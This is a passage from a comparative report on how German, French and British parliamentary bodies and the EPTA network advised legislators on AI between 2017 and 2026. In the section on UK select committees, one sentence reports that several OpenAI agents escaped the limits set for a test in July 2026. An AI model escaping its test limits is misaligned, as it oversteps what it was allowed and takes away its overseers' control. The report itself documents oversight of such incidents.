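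The law had no specific rule for AI that only advises an official. The commission argued that the advice may need a legal basis of its own if officials nearly always follow it, because it is then close to being the decision. Members didn't know how often officials contradict such systems, so they asked for research on this.

Evidence on employment was also limited. Only 6 percent of German companies used AI in 2020, according to the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“* (2020), so the project group could study few workplaces where AI was already routine. Its members still had strong views about what should happen. Lothar Schröder, a commission member and former board member of the trade union ver.di, compared the final report with 21 of the union's demands. He found that the commission had met 15, partly met four, and rejected or ignored two, on state-funded part-time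 training and on protecting whistleblowers. He was partly assessing his own work, but his list shows that the commission's experts also represented interests.

### Risk classes and other disputes

The sharpest dispute about regulation began with another body. The Data Ethics Commission, which advised the government, had recommended sorting AI systems into risk classes in advance. The Enquete Commission could not agree on this, and its members were still arguing about it when they presented their report to the Bundestag:

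- Nadine Schön of the CDU/CSU wanted regulation to depend on where someone uses a system, and opposed a detailed scheme of risk classes.
- Mario Brandenburg of the FDP rejected rules imposed in advance. He compared Germany to a runner in last place who demands a speed limit for everyone else.
- René Röspel of the Social Democrats (SPD) wanted graded risk management, based on the precautionary principle.
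- Petra Sitte of the Left wanted stricter rules as the risk rises, and complained that the commission had not worked hard enough on the question.

The text they did agree on avoids much of this. It recommends an EU-wide strategy, warns against treating all AI as suspect, and limits special requirements to high-risk uses. Each sector's existing regulators would do most of the supervision. The commission saw no urgent need for new liability rules, as long as people could trace what an AI system had done and so prove who was at fault.

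Most parties can accept strict rules for dangerous uses of AI. The Enquete Commission largely left open two questions that are much harder to agree on: who decides which uses are dangerous, and whether they decide before or after something goes wrong.

Members had other serious disagreements. The majority wanted to keep the EU GDPR's balance between privacy and innovation. Schön wanted to move from collecting as little data as possible to handling data carefully, with trustees managing shared data pools. The Left dissented from the chapter on business and work, and Sitte accused the majority of putting Germany's competitiveness before the common good. In the project group on the economy, a minority would have funded only AI that serves the common good, according to a footnote in the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“* (2019). The Greens asked for clear rules on how social media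 platforms use AI to select what people see. The AfD wanted a central AI campus, which the other parties rejected.

The CDU/CSU, then the largest party in the government, was in the minority on data and on media markets, so the majority's recommendations on those subjects were unlikely from the start to be adopted.

### What became of the recommendations?

The EU's AI Act settled the argument about risk classes by sorting AI by risk. But it classifies systems as high-risk largely by what people use them for, so Schön got part of what she wanted. The Enquete Commission supported special rules for high-risk AI, but the idea can't have originated there, because the German members cited the European Commission's White Paper, which already contained it.

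The members also wanted Germany to think about AI in European terms. Anna Christmann of the Greens said that on this point the report was ahead of the government's strategy, which she considered too national. In December 2020 the German Federal Government (2020) updated the strategy and promised to build up networks of AI research and business "in Germany and Europe". This fits what Christmann had asked for, but the government was already working on the update while the commission was sitting, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the commission influenced it.

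The commission recommended modernising co-determination, the system that gives elected works councils a say in how companies treat their staff. Within a year, Germany passed the Works Council Modernisation Act of 2021, which made it easier for a council to bring in an expert when it has to assess AI. The SPD and the unions already wanted stronger works councils, so the commission may have contributed to the law without being the cause.

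Germany has made less progress on openness about the state's own AI. The commission recommended telling citizens about the use of AI, depending on how critical the context is, and giving people affected by a decision enough information to challenge it. In a statement to the Bundestag, Sombetzki (2026) of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch criticised the German bill to implement the AI Act for not creating a national register of where and when the state uses AI. The commission's summary doesn't explicitly recommend a register, but it is hard to see how people could question a system they don't know about.

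Before the commission finished, the Greens argued that such a body can have an effect only if the government examines its proposals and acts on them quickly. They made this argument in a set of questions about the commission's interim recommendations, reproduced in the Bundesregierung's *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*. The digital industry association Bitkom (2019) also wanted quick action, starting the day after parliament debated the interim report.

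### Closed doors and 800 pages

The commission argued about openness from its first meeting, when the Greens wanted every session to be public. Burchardt disagreed. He thought politicians sometimes needed to show where they stood in private, and that he should be able to speak as a scientist without his boss watching on television.

Sitte later complained that the majority had kept the public out for at least a year and a half, until there were results. Brandenburg and Christmann, from two other parties, also thought the commission should have involved the public more or earlier. The commission did publish the experts' presentations and summaries of each project group's work, open an online platform in spring 2020 and answer questions in a livestream that September. The pandemic also forced it to cancel its focus groups. Burchardt's argument is a good reason to close some meetings, but it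 doesn't explain why the online platform opened only about half a year before the commission ended.

The report was easier to criticize for its length. Brandenburg joked that members had discussed high tech for two years and then produced 800 pages of low tech, namely paper. Stefan Sauer of the CDU/CSU replied that members had written only about 500 of those pages and that each project group had supplied a summary. Bitkom (2020) praised the report as a reference work with lasting value. But Schröder and Röspel, who had helped write the report, made their shorter edition because they thought readers could hardly take in the whole thing.

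Hoffmann (2020) wrote in *Nicht besonders clever* that the Enquete Commission had found no convincing answers to the questions AI raises for journalism, such as how algorithms affect what people read.

The report also went out of date quickly, because ChatGPT appeared two years later. The commission had concentrated on systems already in use or likely within a few years, and it treated human-level AI as a remote prospect. Transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, had existed since 2017, but the commission organised its work by field. This approach suits a program that reads X-rays, which a medical regulator can check, but it works less well for ChatGPT because no single sector's regulator is responsible for it.

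### TAB explains ChatGPT

TAB had already been following language technology when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 10 February 2023, the Bundestag's research committee commissioned a study of ChatGPT's impact, according to TAB's *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems*. TAB published the study on 21 April. Five days later, the committee used it as the basis for a public hearing with experts, according to TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag*.

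Albrecht (2023), in *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung*, lists speeches that ChatGPT had by then written for members of the European Parliament and several German state parliaments. ChatGPT had also contributed to an official answer to a Bundestag member's written question, but its role became known only afterwards.

The model behind ChatGPT had 175 billion parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, and learned from 300 billion fragments of text. Albrecht pointed out that the model depends on human work, much of it unpaid or badly paid, because people wrote the texts and gave the feedback that developers used to refine it.

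Albrecht concluded that companies could at least partly automate many tasks that involve text or computer code, including in industries that earlier automation had hardly touched. One of his scenarios was an assistant built into office software, which could save time but also replace staff. He expected cheaper translation and simpler versions of difficult texts to help people who are now excluded. But he thought the models could also increase inequality, because using them well takes skills that not everyone has and prices would probably rise.

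Education got its own chapter because the debate there was especially intense. Teachers hoped that ChatGPT would take over routine tasks and allow new ways of teaching, but they feared that students would cheat in exams and stop learning basic skills. They also worried about privacy. Albrecht's general advice was to use such systems only where users can judge the result themselves or where factual accuracy matters less. That is sensible for an experienced lawyer drafting a letter, but much harder to apply in a school, where students are learning what they can't yet judge.

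The most serious warnings were about public debate. Albrecht expected more computer-written texts that readers can't recognise as such. People could use the models for spam, fraudulent emails and targeted disinformation, and enough of this could undermine trust in public discussion as the place where citizens form their opinions. He did not think automatic detection or better media education worked well enough yet. He also described "automation bias", people's tendency to accept a machine's results uncritically. The Enquete Commission had wanted research on this bias among officials, and ChatGPT made the question more urgent because its errors are well written.

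These were informed expectations rather than measurements. ChatGPT was less than five months old, and Albrecht wrote that nobody could yet foresee where people would use it, so he concentrated on questions for further study and proposed few concrete measures. He did consider international rules such as the planned EU AI Act especially suitable, because a few wealthy companies dominated development and public research was losing ground.

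He also expected language models to handle images and sound, connect to other software, and become smaller and more efficient. All of this has happened. TAB examined autonomous weapons in 2020 and has since turned to AI agents, which are built on models connected to other software.

### Ten weeks or 28 months

The commission took 28 months from its creation to its final report, about 12 times as long as TAB took to produce its paper. Only TAB worked fast enough to help members who had to question experts about ChatGPT in April 2023.

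Albrecht worked faster than the commission and could tell members that language models might replace office workers, but he could not tell them whether the SPD and the CDU/CSU would agree on stronger works councils, or on what terms. The commission could find that out because the legislators who would have to vote on a law took part in it. Its dissents are useful for the same reason, and they went out of date more slowly than the facts in its report. Someone drafting a German AI bill in 2021 could have looked up which parties would resist risk classes and what arguments they would use.

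A parliament can use both methods. The state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia has its own Enquete Commission on AI, which planned a hearing on start-ups and industry for January 2026, according to a trade union federation's statement for the hearing, DGB NRW's *Stellungnahme DGB Bezirk NRW* (2026). Such a commission could ask an expert office for a short paper at the start, so that members spend less time learning the basics, and for an update shortly before they vote.

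## What did the French parliamentary office conclude in 2017, 2024 and 2026?

OPECST called AI mainly beneficial in 2017 and again in 2024, and in all three years it worried that American companies were leaving France behind. Its harshest criticism, in 2024, was that nobody was really in charge of the government's AI strategy. Later French policy matches some of its recommendations, but there is little evidence that OPECST was the reason.

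### Controlled, useful and demystified

In February 2016, the Senate's economic affairs committee requested the first report, *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (2017). Claude de Ganay, a conservative deputy, and Dominique Gillot, a Socialist senator, worked to a tight timetable and deliberately kept to a few issues. They interviewed experts, made visits in France and abroad, and held a day of public hearings in January 2017. OPECST adopted their report unanimously that March.

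"Controlled" AI would be as safe, transparent and fair as possible, and "useful" AI would benefit everyone, after a broad public debate. De Ganay and Gillot wanted to "demystify" AI because they thought resistance to it came largely from unfounded catastrophe stories, including predictions that superhuman AI was close.

The office's 2017 report contains 15 proposals, almost none of which call for binding rules. The first is to avoid overly strict legal limits on research. Others include a charter for AI and robotics, a national institute to lead the debate on ethics, more support for public research, leading European AI companies and at least one international centre of excellence in France. The report also proposes teaching some AI in schools, and a trade fair and television programmes for the general public.

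The government presented its own strategy in full on 21 March 2017, a week after OPECST's vote, according to France Stratégie and CNNum's *Anticiper les impacts économiques et sociaux de l'intelligence artificielle* (2017). The government soon abandoned that plan and in September asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician and newly elected deputy, to prepare another. President Macron based his March 2018 strategy on Villani's report. The strategy led to four interdisciplinary AI institutes, which fits the 2017 proposal for a centre of excellence.

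Villani knew the proposal, since he praised the 2017 report at a hearing recorded in OPECST's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle*. But as a mathematician, he could easily have concluded without OPECST that France should fund research centres.

### A request from both chambers

In July 2023 the governing bodies of the Assemblée nationale and the Senate jointly asked OPECST to study the latest developments in AI. Such joint requests are rare, and this one marked the office's 40th anniversary. OPECST appointed four rapporteurs from different political parties: Huguette Tiegna of Macron's party, Alexandre Sabatou of the far-right National Rally, the conservative Patrick Chaize and the Socialist Corinne Narassiguin. Tiegna lost her seat in the 2024 election and so could not sign the report.

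Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin (2024), in *ChatGPT, et après ?*, described AI as a chain of about ten steps, starting with energy and raw materials. Manufacturers turn silicon into chips, using specialised design software and machines that etch circuits at a molecular scale. Other companies collect, clean and store data, and rent out computing power. Developers then design a model, train it and adjust it for particular uses. The last step, and the only one the public sees, is an application such as ChatGPT.

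This is a helpful way to explain dependence to legislators, because a country can have a good chatbot company and still rely on foreign suppliers for everything the chatbot runs on. About two thirds of the world's chips came from Taiwan, and Nvidia, an American company, dominated the supply of AI processors. France's public supercomputer Jean Zay was due to have 1,456 Nvidia H100 processors by the end of 2024. Elon Musk's xAI had 100,000 in one machine and planned to double that within months.

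The economic analysis is weaker. The summary gives $600 billion as the revenue Nvidia would need to earn a return on its investment. This seems to confuse Nvidia with its customers, who bought the processors and have to recover the cost.

The rapporteurs feared that France and Europe would become a "digital colony", a phrase a French senator had used in 2013. They thought that EU regulation could not make up for the lead of American and Chinese companies, and that Europe needed strong companies of its own.

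### Language and ways of thinking

The French office emphasised culture more than the other four did. Sabatou and colleagues argued that large language models favour the English language and American culture, and that their wide use would impoverish other languages. They wanted models trained on data that represent French culture faithfully.

They also warned of "cognitive uniformity". Language models work by induction, generalising from examples, whereas a mathematical proof works by deduction from rules. The rapporteurs argued that if everyone relies on these models, people may all come to think inductively and neglect deduction.

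The argument about language is persuasive, since a model can only learn from the texts it is trained on. The argument about thinking is much more speculative. When Narassiguin presented it, she said that young adults can concentrate for nine seconds, one second longer than a goldfish. That comparison is popular, but no sound research supports it.

### Other countries and global governance

Sabatou and the other rapporteurs compared the French strategy with 17 others, including those of six EU countries: Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Estonia and Finland. They admired Finland for teaching AI to the general public, Spain for protecting its language and culture, and the Netherlands for a coalition in which companies, universities and the state work together through seven regional centres.

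The rapporteurs criticised France's handling of AI. The national coordinator for AI had no real authority, the post was repeatedly vacant, and the strategy moved from one presidential announcement to the next without clear direction. The state auditors had found in 2023 that France had continued to lose ground since 2018. A government commission then proposed spending €27 billion over five years, but the rapporteurs thought this unlikely to happen, and Macron had announced €400 million for nine centres.

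They also counted about ten projects for governing AI worldwide, including those of the UN, UNESCO, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7, the G20 and China. They thought this was too many to be effective and wanted a single body to take over.

### Eighteen recommendations

Five of the recommendations were for the AI summit that France was to host in Paris in February 2025:

- Adopt a broad approach to AI and give up the exclusive focus on risk, and add education and digital sovereignty to the agenda.
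- Put global governance under the UN alone.
- Start on worldwide regulation covering the whole chain, drawing on the work of the OECD and the EU.
- Announce a European research and industry programme with at least Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain.
- Give one deputy and one senator seats on the summit's steering committee.

The other 13 concerned French policy.

| Subject | Recommendations |
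|---|---|
| Industry | Build an independent French or European AI industry along the whole chain; bring companies and researchers together, with regional centres; revive Confiance.ai, a cheap programme for trustworthy industrial AI |
| Government | Set objectives and budgets and evaluate the results; run the policy from the highest level; let OPECST monitor it |
| Skills and work | Teach AI to pupils, workers and the public; support workers as AI arrives; hold national talks with employers and unions |
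| Research and standards | Fund public research into several kinds of AI; defend French interests on standards committees |
| Culture | Keep control of data from French-speaking cultures; reform copyright |

Readers can check whether some of the recommendations were carried out because they are specific. For example, a minister could have restarted Confiance.ai, which cost €3.75 million a year and had ended in 2024. The call for an independent industry along the whole AI value chain is harder to check because it has no budget or deadline.

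### Ten members vote

OPECST discussed the report for about two hours on 28 November 2024. The minutes, *Compte rendu n° 198* (2024), list ten of OPECST's 36 members as present, including the three rapporteurs.

The liveliest disagreement, between co-authors Sabatou and Narassiguin, was about sovereignty. Sabatou wanted France to do as much as possible by itself, and reminded members that it had built high-speed trains and nuclear power stations. Narassiguin thought sovereignty made more sense at European level, with France specialising in niches as the Dutch do. Both could sign the recommendation because it called for a "French or European" industry.

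They also differed on regulation. Senator Anne-Catherine Loisier warned against regulating too early, before Europe had companies of its own. Sabatou agreed and said that was why he preferred rules at UN level. Narassiguin defended European rules, which she said push foreign companies to adapt if they want to sell in Europe. When the chair, Stéphane Piednoir, asked whether the UN plan was realistic, she conceded that no binding framework would emerge soon, because the United States and China want different things. She also dismissed a moratorium on AI as completely illusory.

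Senator Daniel Salmon objected that the first recommendation could give the impression that OPECST wanted to hide the risks. He voted for the report anyway, and the vote was unanimous.

### What moved faster than expected

By 2026 the report needed an update. OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 222* (2026) records a public hearing on 2 April at which Piednoir said some developments were arriving faster than members had imagined. Sabatou, who had said in November 2024 that generative AI might be slowing down, told witnesses that most tests showed exponential progress.

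One reason was reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Patrick Pérez, who runs the French AI laboratory Kyutai, said that in a year language models had gone from primary school to university level in some fields. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of Inria said that they had gone from student to researcher level in mathematics. Some of his colleagues could now complete in hours proofs that would once have taken weeks. Some senior programmers hardly wrote code any more and no longer had time to check what the AI wrote.

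The 2024 report correctly identified AI agents as a trend to watch but misjudged how fast they would develop. It also covered prompt engineering, which means wording instructions to a model, including a technique that breaks a problem into stages. Arthur Grimonpont of the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety centre, later pointed out that nobody talked about prompt engineering any more, though everyone had two years earlier.

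The 2024 summary says that private companies dominate AI research. Another witness, the computer scientist Jean Ponce, called this false for computer vision and robotics, though he accepted that university laboratories struggle to get enough computing power for large language models.

OPECST adopted its conclusions on 30 April. Narassiguin acknowledged that parts of the 2024 report were already obsolete, according to OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 223* (2026). The new conclusions contain seven recommendations:

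- Support research by public bodies and companies together, and connect start-ups with business customers.
- Fund varied basic research, because nobody can predict the next breakthrough.
- Develop "frugal" AI, which needs less data, computing power and energy.
- Measure AI's effect on the climate better, and favour uses that help the energy transition.
- Train employees, pupils and students.
- Get companies to act against "shadow AI", the tools that staff use without permission.
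- Apply French and European AI rules strictly.

The biggest change was in the rapporteurs' position on EU regulation. In 2024 they described it as complex and bad for innovation. In 2026 they wanted the authorities to punish companies that broke it, because AI was spreading disinformation and making cyberattacks easier.

Their technical judgement was less reliable. Sabatou told members that reasoning models produce only an illusion of mathematical reasoning, as two witnesses had argued. That is hard to reconcile with what Gerbeau had reported about proofs. Legislators need to know what a system can do, and a correct proof is useful whether or not the process that produced it counts as reasoning.

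The conclusions also pass over frugal AI's dependence on large-scale training. At the hearing, Sabatou asked whether frugality was just an excuse for Europe's lack of money. Pérez replied that robots and vehicles need small models in any case. But Laurent Simon, a professor at Bordeaux, explained that a model must first learn language from enormous amounts of text, which can't be done frugally. Developers can cut the model down afterwards, but a French company that does this with an American model still depends on whoever trained the original.

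Deputy Arnaud Saint-Martin raised a similar problem with data centres. Campus IA, which he described as Europe's largest, was being built in his constituency with €35 billion from Abu Dhabi. He doubted that computing power funded this way would make France sovereign.

### What became of the recommendations?

The Paris summit was broad, as OPECST had wanted. Its declaration, which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign, dealt with jobs, energy and access to AI as well as safety. But Macron had chosen five themes, including culture and the future of work, before OPECST reported, so the summit would probably have been broad anyway.

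The summit did not put global governance under the UN alone. In April 2026, Grimonpont was still asking for negotiations on a binding international agreement. He also mentioned an initiative on advanced AI backed by France, Germany and the European Commission. It resembles the proposed European programme but involves fewer countries.

There has been more activity in French policy. Witnesses at the 2026 hearing described several schemes:

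- Nine university AI centres, which Macron had announced in May 2024, six months before the report
- AI Factory France, launched in 2025 under a European programme, which offers access to computing power, data and technical support
- Osez l'IA, a government plan of July 2025 that promotes French AI products to other companies
- A national institute for evaluating the security of AI

The two schemes from 2025 fit OPECST's wish to bring the French industry together, but none of the witnesses credited OPECST with them. Training has lagged. Only 21 percent of employees in a December 2025 Ipsos survey had taken a course on AI, and OPECST repeated its recommendation on training. It also called for strict application of the rules, but three months later the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

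OPECST had asked to monitor the government's AI policy, but on 30 April 2026 its members did not review what had happened to the 18 recommendations.

### Politicians as authors

A Socialist and a member of the National Rally both signed the finding that France's AI strategy lacked leadership, and each can repeat it in their own chamber. POST's staff could hardly have written anything so blunt. Tiegna's departure may partly explain the tone, because it left nobody from the president's party working on the report.

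Politicians also bring their own preoccupations. The full 2024 report has a section on why AI systems become "woke", a heading TAB would probably not have chosen. Daniel Andler, a philosopher on OPECST's scientific council, noticed another bias at the 2026 hearing, where nearly everyone was interested in AI and supported its development, so they tended to convince one another that it would work.

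Compromise also has drawbacks. The phrase "French or European" obscures a choice that a minister with a limited budget has to make. Members also vote on whether to publish a report, so one that divides them may never appear. On the same morning that OPECST adopted its AI conclusions, it rejected a note on the pesticide acetamiprid by six votes to six, even though its two rapporteurs, from opposing parties, had agreed on the text. Critics said the note lacked figures and context, while one of the rapporteurs suspected political motives.

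The national framing is useful to French legislators, who can change little beyond French policy, though it tends to shift attention from what AI does to who owns it. More French companies would reduce France's dependence on American ones, but a French chatbot can invent facts or help a fraudster as easily as an American one.

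## What did the UK's POST tell members about AI?

POST told members of the UK Parliament that AI could improve services such as health care, but could also discriminate, invade people's privacy and make jobs worse. Unlike OPECST's rapporteurs, POST is not allowed to make recommendations, and it usually left members to decide how serious each problem was. It focused on harms that AI was already causing or might soon cause, and wrote less about what far more capable systems could do.

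### Four pages and 130 references

POST's *Latest research* describes POSTnotes as the office's standard peer-reviewed briefings, POSTbriefs as briefings for more urgent requests, and rapid responses as short articles on fast-moving research.

POSTnotes are short but dense. POST's *Interpretable machine learning* (2020), by Lorna Christie, cites more than 130 sources in four pages. To fit that much in, authors have to reduce whole debates to a sentence or two.

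One such debate is about "black boxes", machine learning systems so complex that nobody can fully follow how they reach a decision. Parliament could ban them from criminal justice with little downside if simpler systems were just as accurate, but otherwise a ban would lead to more wrong decisions. Christie wrote that "some stakeholders" think requiring understandable methods would sometimes limit what the technology can do, while "others argue" that understandable systems need not be less accurate and could often replace complex ones.

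Only the endnotes identify these people. For "some stakeholders", they cite a book, a workshop paper and an article from the website Data Science Ninja. For "others", they cite a single paper by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Christie also cited the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, for the narrower point that simpler methods may not match a black box in some uses, such as spotting unusual events in video. Christie's summary is fair, but it doesn't tell members how many others in Rudin's field share her view.

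The term "some stakeholders" can also refer to people whose identity members would want to know. Later on that page, it describes those who want to keep black boxes out of decisions that could significantly affect someone's life. The endnote lists the House of Lords committee on AI among them, though Christie had named the committee on her first page when crediting its recommendation.

### Black boxes and hospitals

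Christie mainly asked how people can understand or check a system's decisions. Developers can build a simple system from the start or use special tools to examine a complex one. One tool is a simpler model that roughly copies the complex one's behaviour. With another, a rejected loan applicant can learn what would have changed the result, such as a higher income. Christie warned that an oversimplified explanation could make users think they understand a system when they don't, and so rely on it too much.

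People want explanations of AI decisions more in some situations than in others. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asked a citizens' jury of 36 people about this, and they thought explanations mattered more in recruitment and criminal justice than in health care, where they cared more about accuracy.

Christie also reported a legal dispute over whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. Guidance attached to the law mentions such a right, but some academics pointed out that the guidance isn't binding. The ICO held that organisations must explain their decisions anyway. The rules cover only decisions made entirely by machine, and few important decisions are made that way. This part of the briefing is more useful to a legislator than the part about accuracy, because Parliament could settle the dispute by amending the law.

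POST's *AI and Healthcare* (2020) covers AI's likely effects on the cost, quality and staffing of health care, and the obstacles to using it in the National Health Service (NHS). The paper is dated December 2020, but POST released it on 18 January 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *UK Parliament research briefing on AI in the UK healthcare system* (2021).

Much of the evidence for benefits came from development tests and forecasts. Some systems had matched or beaten clinicians at diagnosing skin cancer and a diabetic eye disease, but few studies had compared them in real clinics. A Google system for detecting eye disease was as accurate as a specialist during development but did badly in several Thai hospitals because the scans there were poorer. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, estimated that AI and automation could save the NHS £12.5 billion a year by freeing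 up staff time. POST said such estimates vary but gave no others, so readers couldn't tell whether this one was high or low.

The main disagreement was about how AI would affect care. Some people feared that it would dehumanise medicine, while others expected automation to give staff more time with patients. Privacy was also a problem. In a 2018 survey of 2,080 UK adults, about half would share anonymised data with research institutions, but only 12 percent would share it with companies to improve health care. It was also unclear who would be liable if a clinician followed bad advice from an AI system and harmed a patient. The clinician, the developer and the hospital could all face claims, and courts had little precedent to guide them.

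### After ChatGPT

POST adviser Devyani Gajjar wrote the office's *Artificial intelligence: An explainer* in December 2023. It covered how AI works, what it can do, why it had advanced and what worried people about it. In an article for the magazine *Science in Parliament*, Gajjar (2024) traced the excitement about AI to ChatGPT and its rivals. Many people found it increasingly hard to tell these chatbots' writing from human work.

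On 9 January 2024, POST followed the explainer with POSTnote 708, which covered the issues AI raises for policymakers and how UK law already addressed them. The UK had no law specifically on AI, and the government wanted existing regulators to apply existing laws. Some of the people POST heard from wanted further measures, including mandatory impact assessments, bans on certain uses, and a right to have a person step in when someone challenges an AI's decision. There were also concerns that regulators lacked the staff, expertise and money to regulate AI, which would be a problem even if the government's approach were right.

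The key points of this POSTnote list AI's implications for security, privacy, transparency, liability, labour rights, intellectual property, disinformation and democracy. They don't rank these problems or mention loss of control.

The choice of contributors may partly explain this. Of the 19 people POST thanked by name, three worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, two at the Mozilla Foundation, and two at Google or Google DeepMind. Six more came from universities, and the other six from bodies such as the Trades Union Congress and the civil liberties group Liberty. None of the 19 came from an organisation that works mainly on catastrophic risk. POST can summarise its contributors' views impartially and still miss a subject that none of them raises.

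Two weeks later POST published a glossary of AI terms and a POSTnote on AI in education. POST reported research suggesting that ChatGPT and similar tools could write answers good enough to pass some exams, and concerns that relying on them too much could erode teaching, writing and reasoning skills.

### How is AI affecting society?

POST returned to the broad question in May 2024 with a rapid response called *How is artificial intelligence affecting society?*, which dealt mainly with bias, work, police surveillance and copyright. Its author, Ansh Bhatnagar, also wrote the January policy note, according to POST's *Ansh Bhatnagar* page.

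He was unusually direct about bias: "Biased AI systems have already caused real-world harm." His first example is weak because it concerns an experimental system for ranking job applicants that Amazon reportedly scrapped. His second, the study of racial bias in American health care software that GAO also cited, is much better.

POST described both benefits and drawbacks for the other subjects. AI can make hiring and management more efficient, and the consultancy McKinsey forecast that it could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the global economy. But workers under AI monitoring had reported high levels of anxiety, and unions were concerned about automated pay decisions. POST presented McKinsey's figure and the workers' anxiety side by side, though one is a forecast and the other is reported experience. Facial recognition can help police find criminals faster, but civil liberties groups had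 objected strongly to a plan to let police search the passport photo database.

Copyright was the most immediate political dispute. The government had brought AI developers and rights holders together to agree on a voluntary code, but they had failed to do so. Two select committees had asked the government to act, and one complained that doing nothing favoured the developers. Bhatnagar reported the committees' views without saying whether he agreed.

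Other risks got very little space. There is a passing reference to deepfakes and another to the AI summit the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but nothing about the dangers from advanced models that governments met there to discuss. POST covered some of the missing subjects separately, in POSTnotes on disinformation in April 2024 and biometric data in September. In October, it published short scans of coming issues, including AI regulation and AI's effects on work, education and the creative industries.

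### Briefings from 2025 and 2026

Since then, POST has mostly examined particular uses of AI, according to lists on its website such as *Digital technologies*. Several of the briefings below cover wider subjects, with AI as only one part. POST also covered a military targeting system in May 2026.

| Date | Subject | Format | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI in mental health care | Two POSTnotes | What could AI offer, and what ethical and regulatory problems does it raise? |
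| December 2025 | AI and employment | POSTnote 757 | How are workplaces using AI, and how does it affect jobs and working conditions? |
| March 2026 | Data centres | POSTnote | How many does the UK have, and how do they affect the environment? |
| 2026 | Police facial recognition | Rapid response | How do police use it, and what are the opportunities and concerns? |
| June 2026 | AI for cyber resilience | Rapid response | How can AI help protect critical services as threats change? |
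| July 2026 | Facial age estimation | Rapid response | How accurately can AI judge a person's age from an image? |
| August 2026 | AI and children's learning | Rapid response | How does AI affect learning in schools? |
| 2026 | Children's use of screens and AI | POSTnote | What are the benefits, risks and effects on development? |
| 2026 | Digital sovereignty | POSTnote | How sovereign is the UK, and should it become more so? |

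POST's last question was whether more sovereignty was desirable at all. OPECST's role is quite different, and its rapporteurs recommended an independent French or European AI industry. GAO's auditors went through police records for its work on facial recognition in the United States, but POST has no auditors to do this and depends on what others have found.

Sandra Leaton Gray, an education professor at University College London, wrote the August 2026 briefing on schools. She found that the evidence for tools such as ChatGPT is most consistent when teachers use them to give pupils feedback, which can improve engagement and some aspects of literacy. A review of 45 studies found that lessons about AI help children understand it, but the studies were mostly small and short.

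Leaton Gray found far less evidence on the fear that pupils will let AI do their thinking for them. Few researchers have followed schoolchildren for long enough to find out. AI could also widen or narrow the gap between rich and poor pupils, depending on who has access and how well teachers use it.

The briefing ends with six questions for policymakers, including what long-term research the country needs and how the government might buy AI tools effectively. A member could easily put either of these to a minister. But questions can also contain advice. Leaton Gray had already warned that, without steady investment in teacher training, differences between schools might worsen inequality, which comes close to recommending that investment.

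### Libraries and committees

The libraries of the two Houses also produce impartial briefings on AI, but they concentrate more than POST on law, government policy and upcoming debates. The House of Commons Library's *AI regulation in the UK* page, for example, includes introductions to AI regulation and AI safety. The House of Lords Library wrote a briefing for a debate on AI and human relationships that the Archbishop of Canterbury proposed for 5 June 2026. It has also covered autonomous AI and loss of control.

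Select committees, unlike POST and the libraries, can recommend action and press ministers for answers. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits set for a test. By 4 September, the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had written to the minister for AI asking for an update on this and other matters (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). POST can tell members what happened in such an incident and what experts think of it, but it can't tell them that the government should have done more.

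### The price of neutrality

Because POST is neutral, members of any party can quote a POSTnote without seeming to take a side, and POST can publish one without their votes. OPECST's members must approve its notes by vote, and a tie blocked one on a pesticide.

But members then have to judge the risks themselves, and most aren't specialists. A member with time to press for only one change to a bill can learn from the January 2024 key points that AI affects both copyright and security, but not which could do more damage. If members treat everything on such a list as equally serious, they will overrate some problems and underrate others.

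POST could help members more without making recommendations. Leaton Gray stayed within the rules and still told members which findings were consistent, which were weak and where there was hardly any research. This is more helpful than reporting what "some stakeholders" think, as POST papers did in 2020 and 2024.

Grading the evidence works less well for harms that haven't happened yet. "Limited evidence" may mean that a danger is unlikely, or that nobody has had a chance to study it, and a busy reader will probably assume the first. POST will soon have to deal with this problem. In July 2026 it approved a project on the future of AI, covering which models are coming, what they will be able to do and how safe they will be. In mid-September the project was still listed under *Future research*. POST could name the specialists behind each forecast and say how many others agree with them without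 breaking the rule against recommendations.

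## How did national AI debates differ in the joint EPTA reports?

Members of the EPTA network have written two joint reports on AI since ChatGPT came out, *Generative Artificial Intelligence. Opportunities, Risks and Policy Challenges* (2023) and *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024). Many of the offices raised the same concerns, especially about fake content and dependence on a few large, mostly American companies. Their countries differed more over what the state should do. Sweden created an agency to counter foreign disinformation and Spain's government approved a draft law against deepfakes, but the Dutch government decided that labelling or refuting disinformation was not its job.

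### One set of questions, many authors

A different office holds the EPTA presidency each year. That office organises a conference, sends the other members common questions for an accompanying report, and synthesises their national chapters, sometimes with help.

The host in 2023 was CAPCIT, the Catalan parliament's advisory board on science and technology. Fifteen offices contributed, and editors from Catalonia, Denmark, Germany and Norway wrote the synthesis. EPTA gave the offices six questions to ask members of their parliaments.

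The Norwegian Board of Technology, the host in 2024, had a template with three questions on each of three topics: political campaigns and public debate, AI in parliaments and public services, and democratic control of AI. One question on each topic was whether the responding office had studied the subject itself.

### Work, schools and copyright in 2023

EPTA's 2023 report covered democracy, health, education and work, but most offices wrote about only one of these. The Greek chapter is about work and the Japanese chapter is about education, so they can't be used to compare how the two countries handled the same problem. No chapter has health in its title, and the editors based the health part of the synthesis partly on a 2022 Norwegian study.

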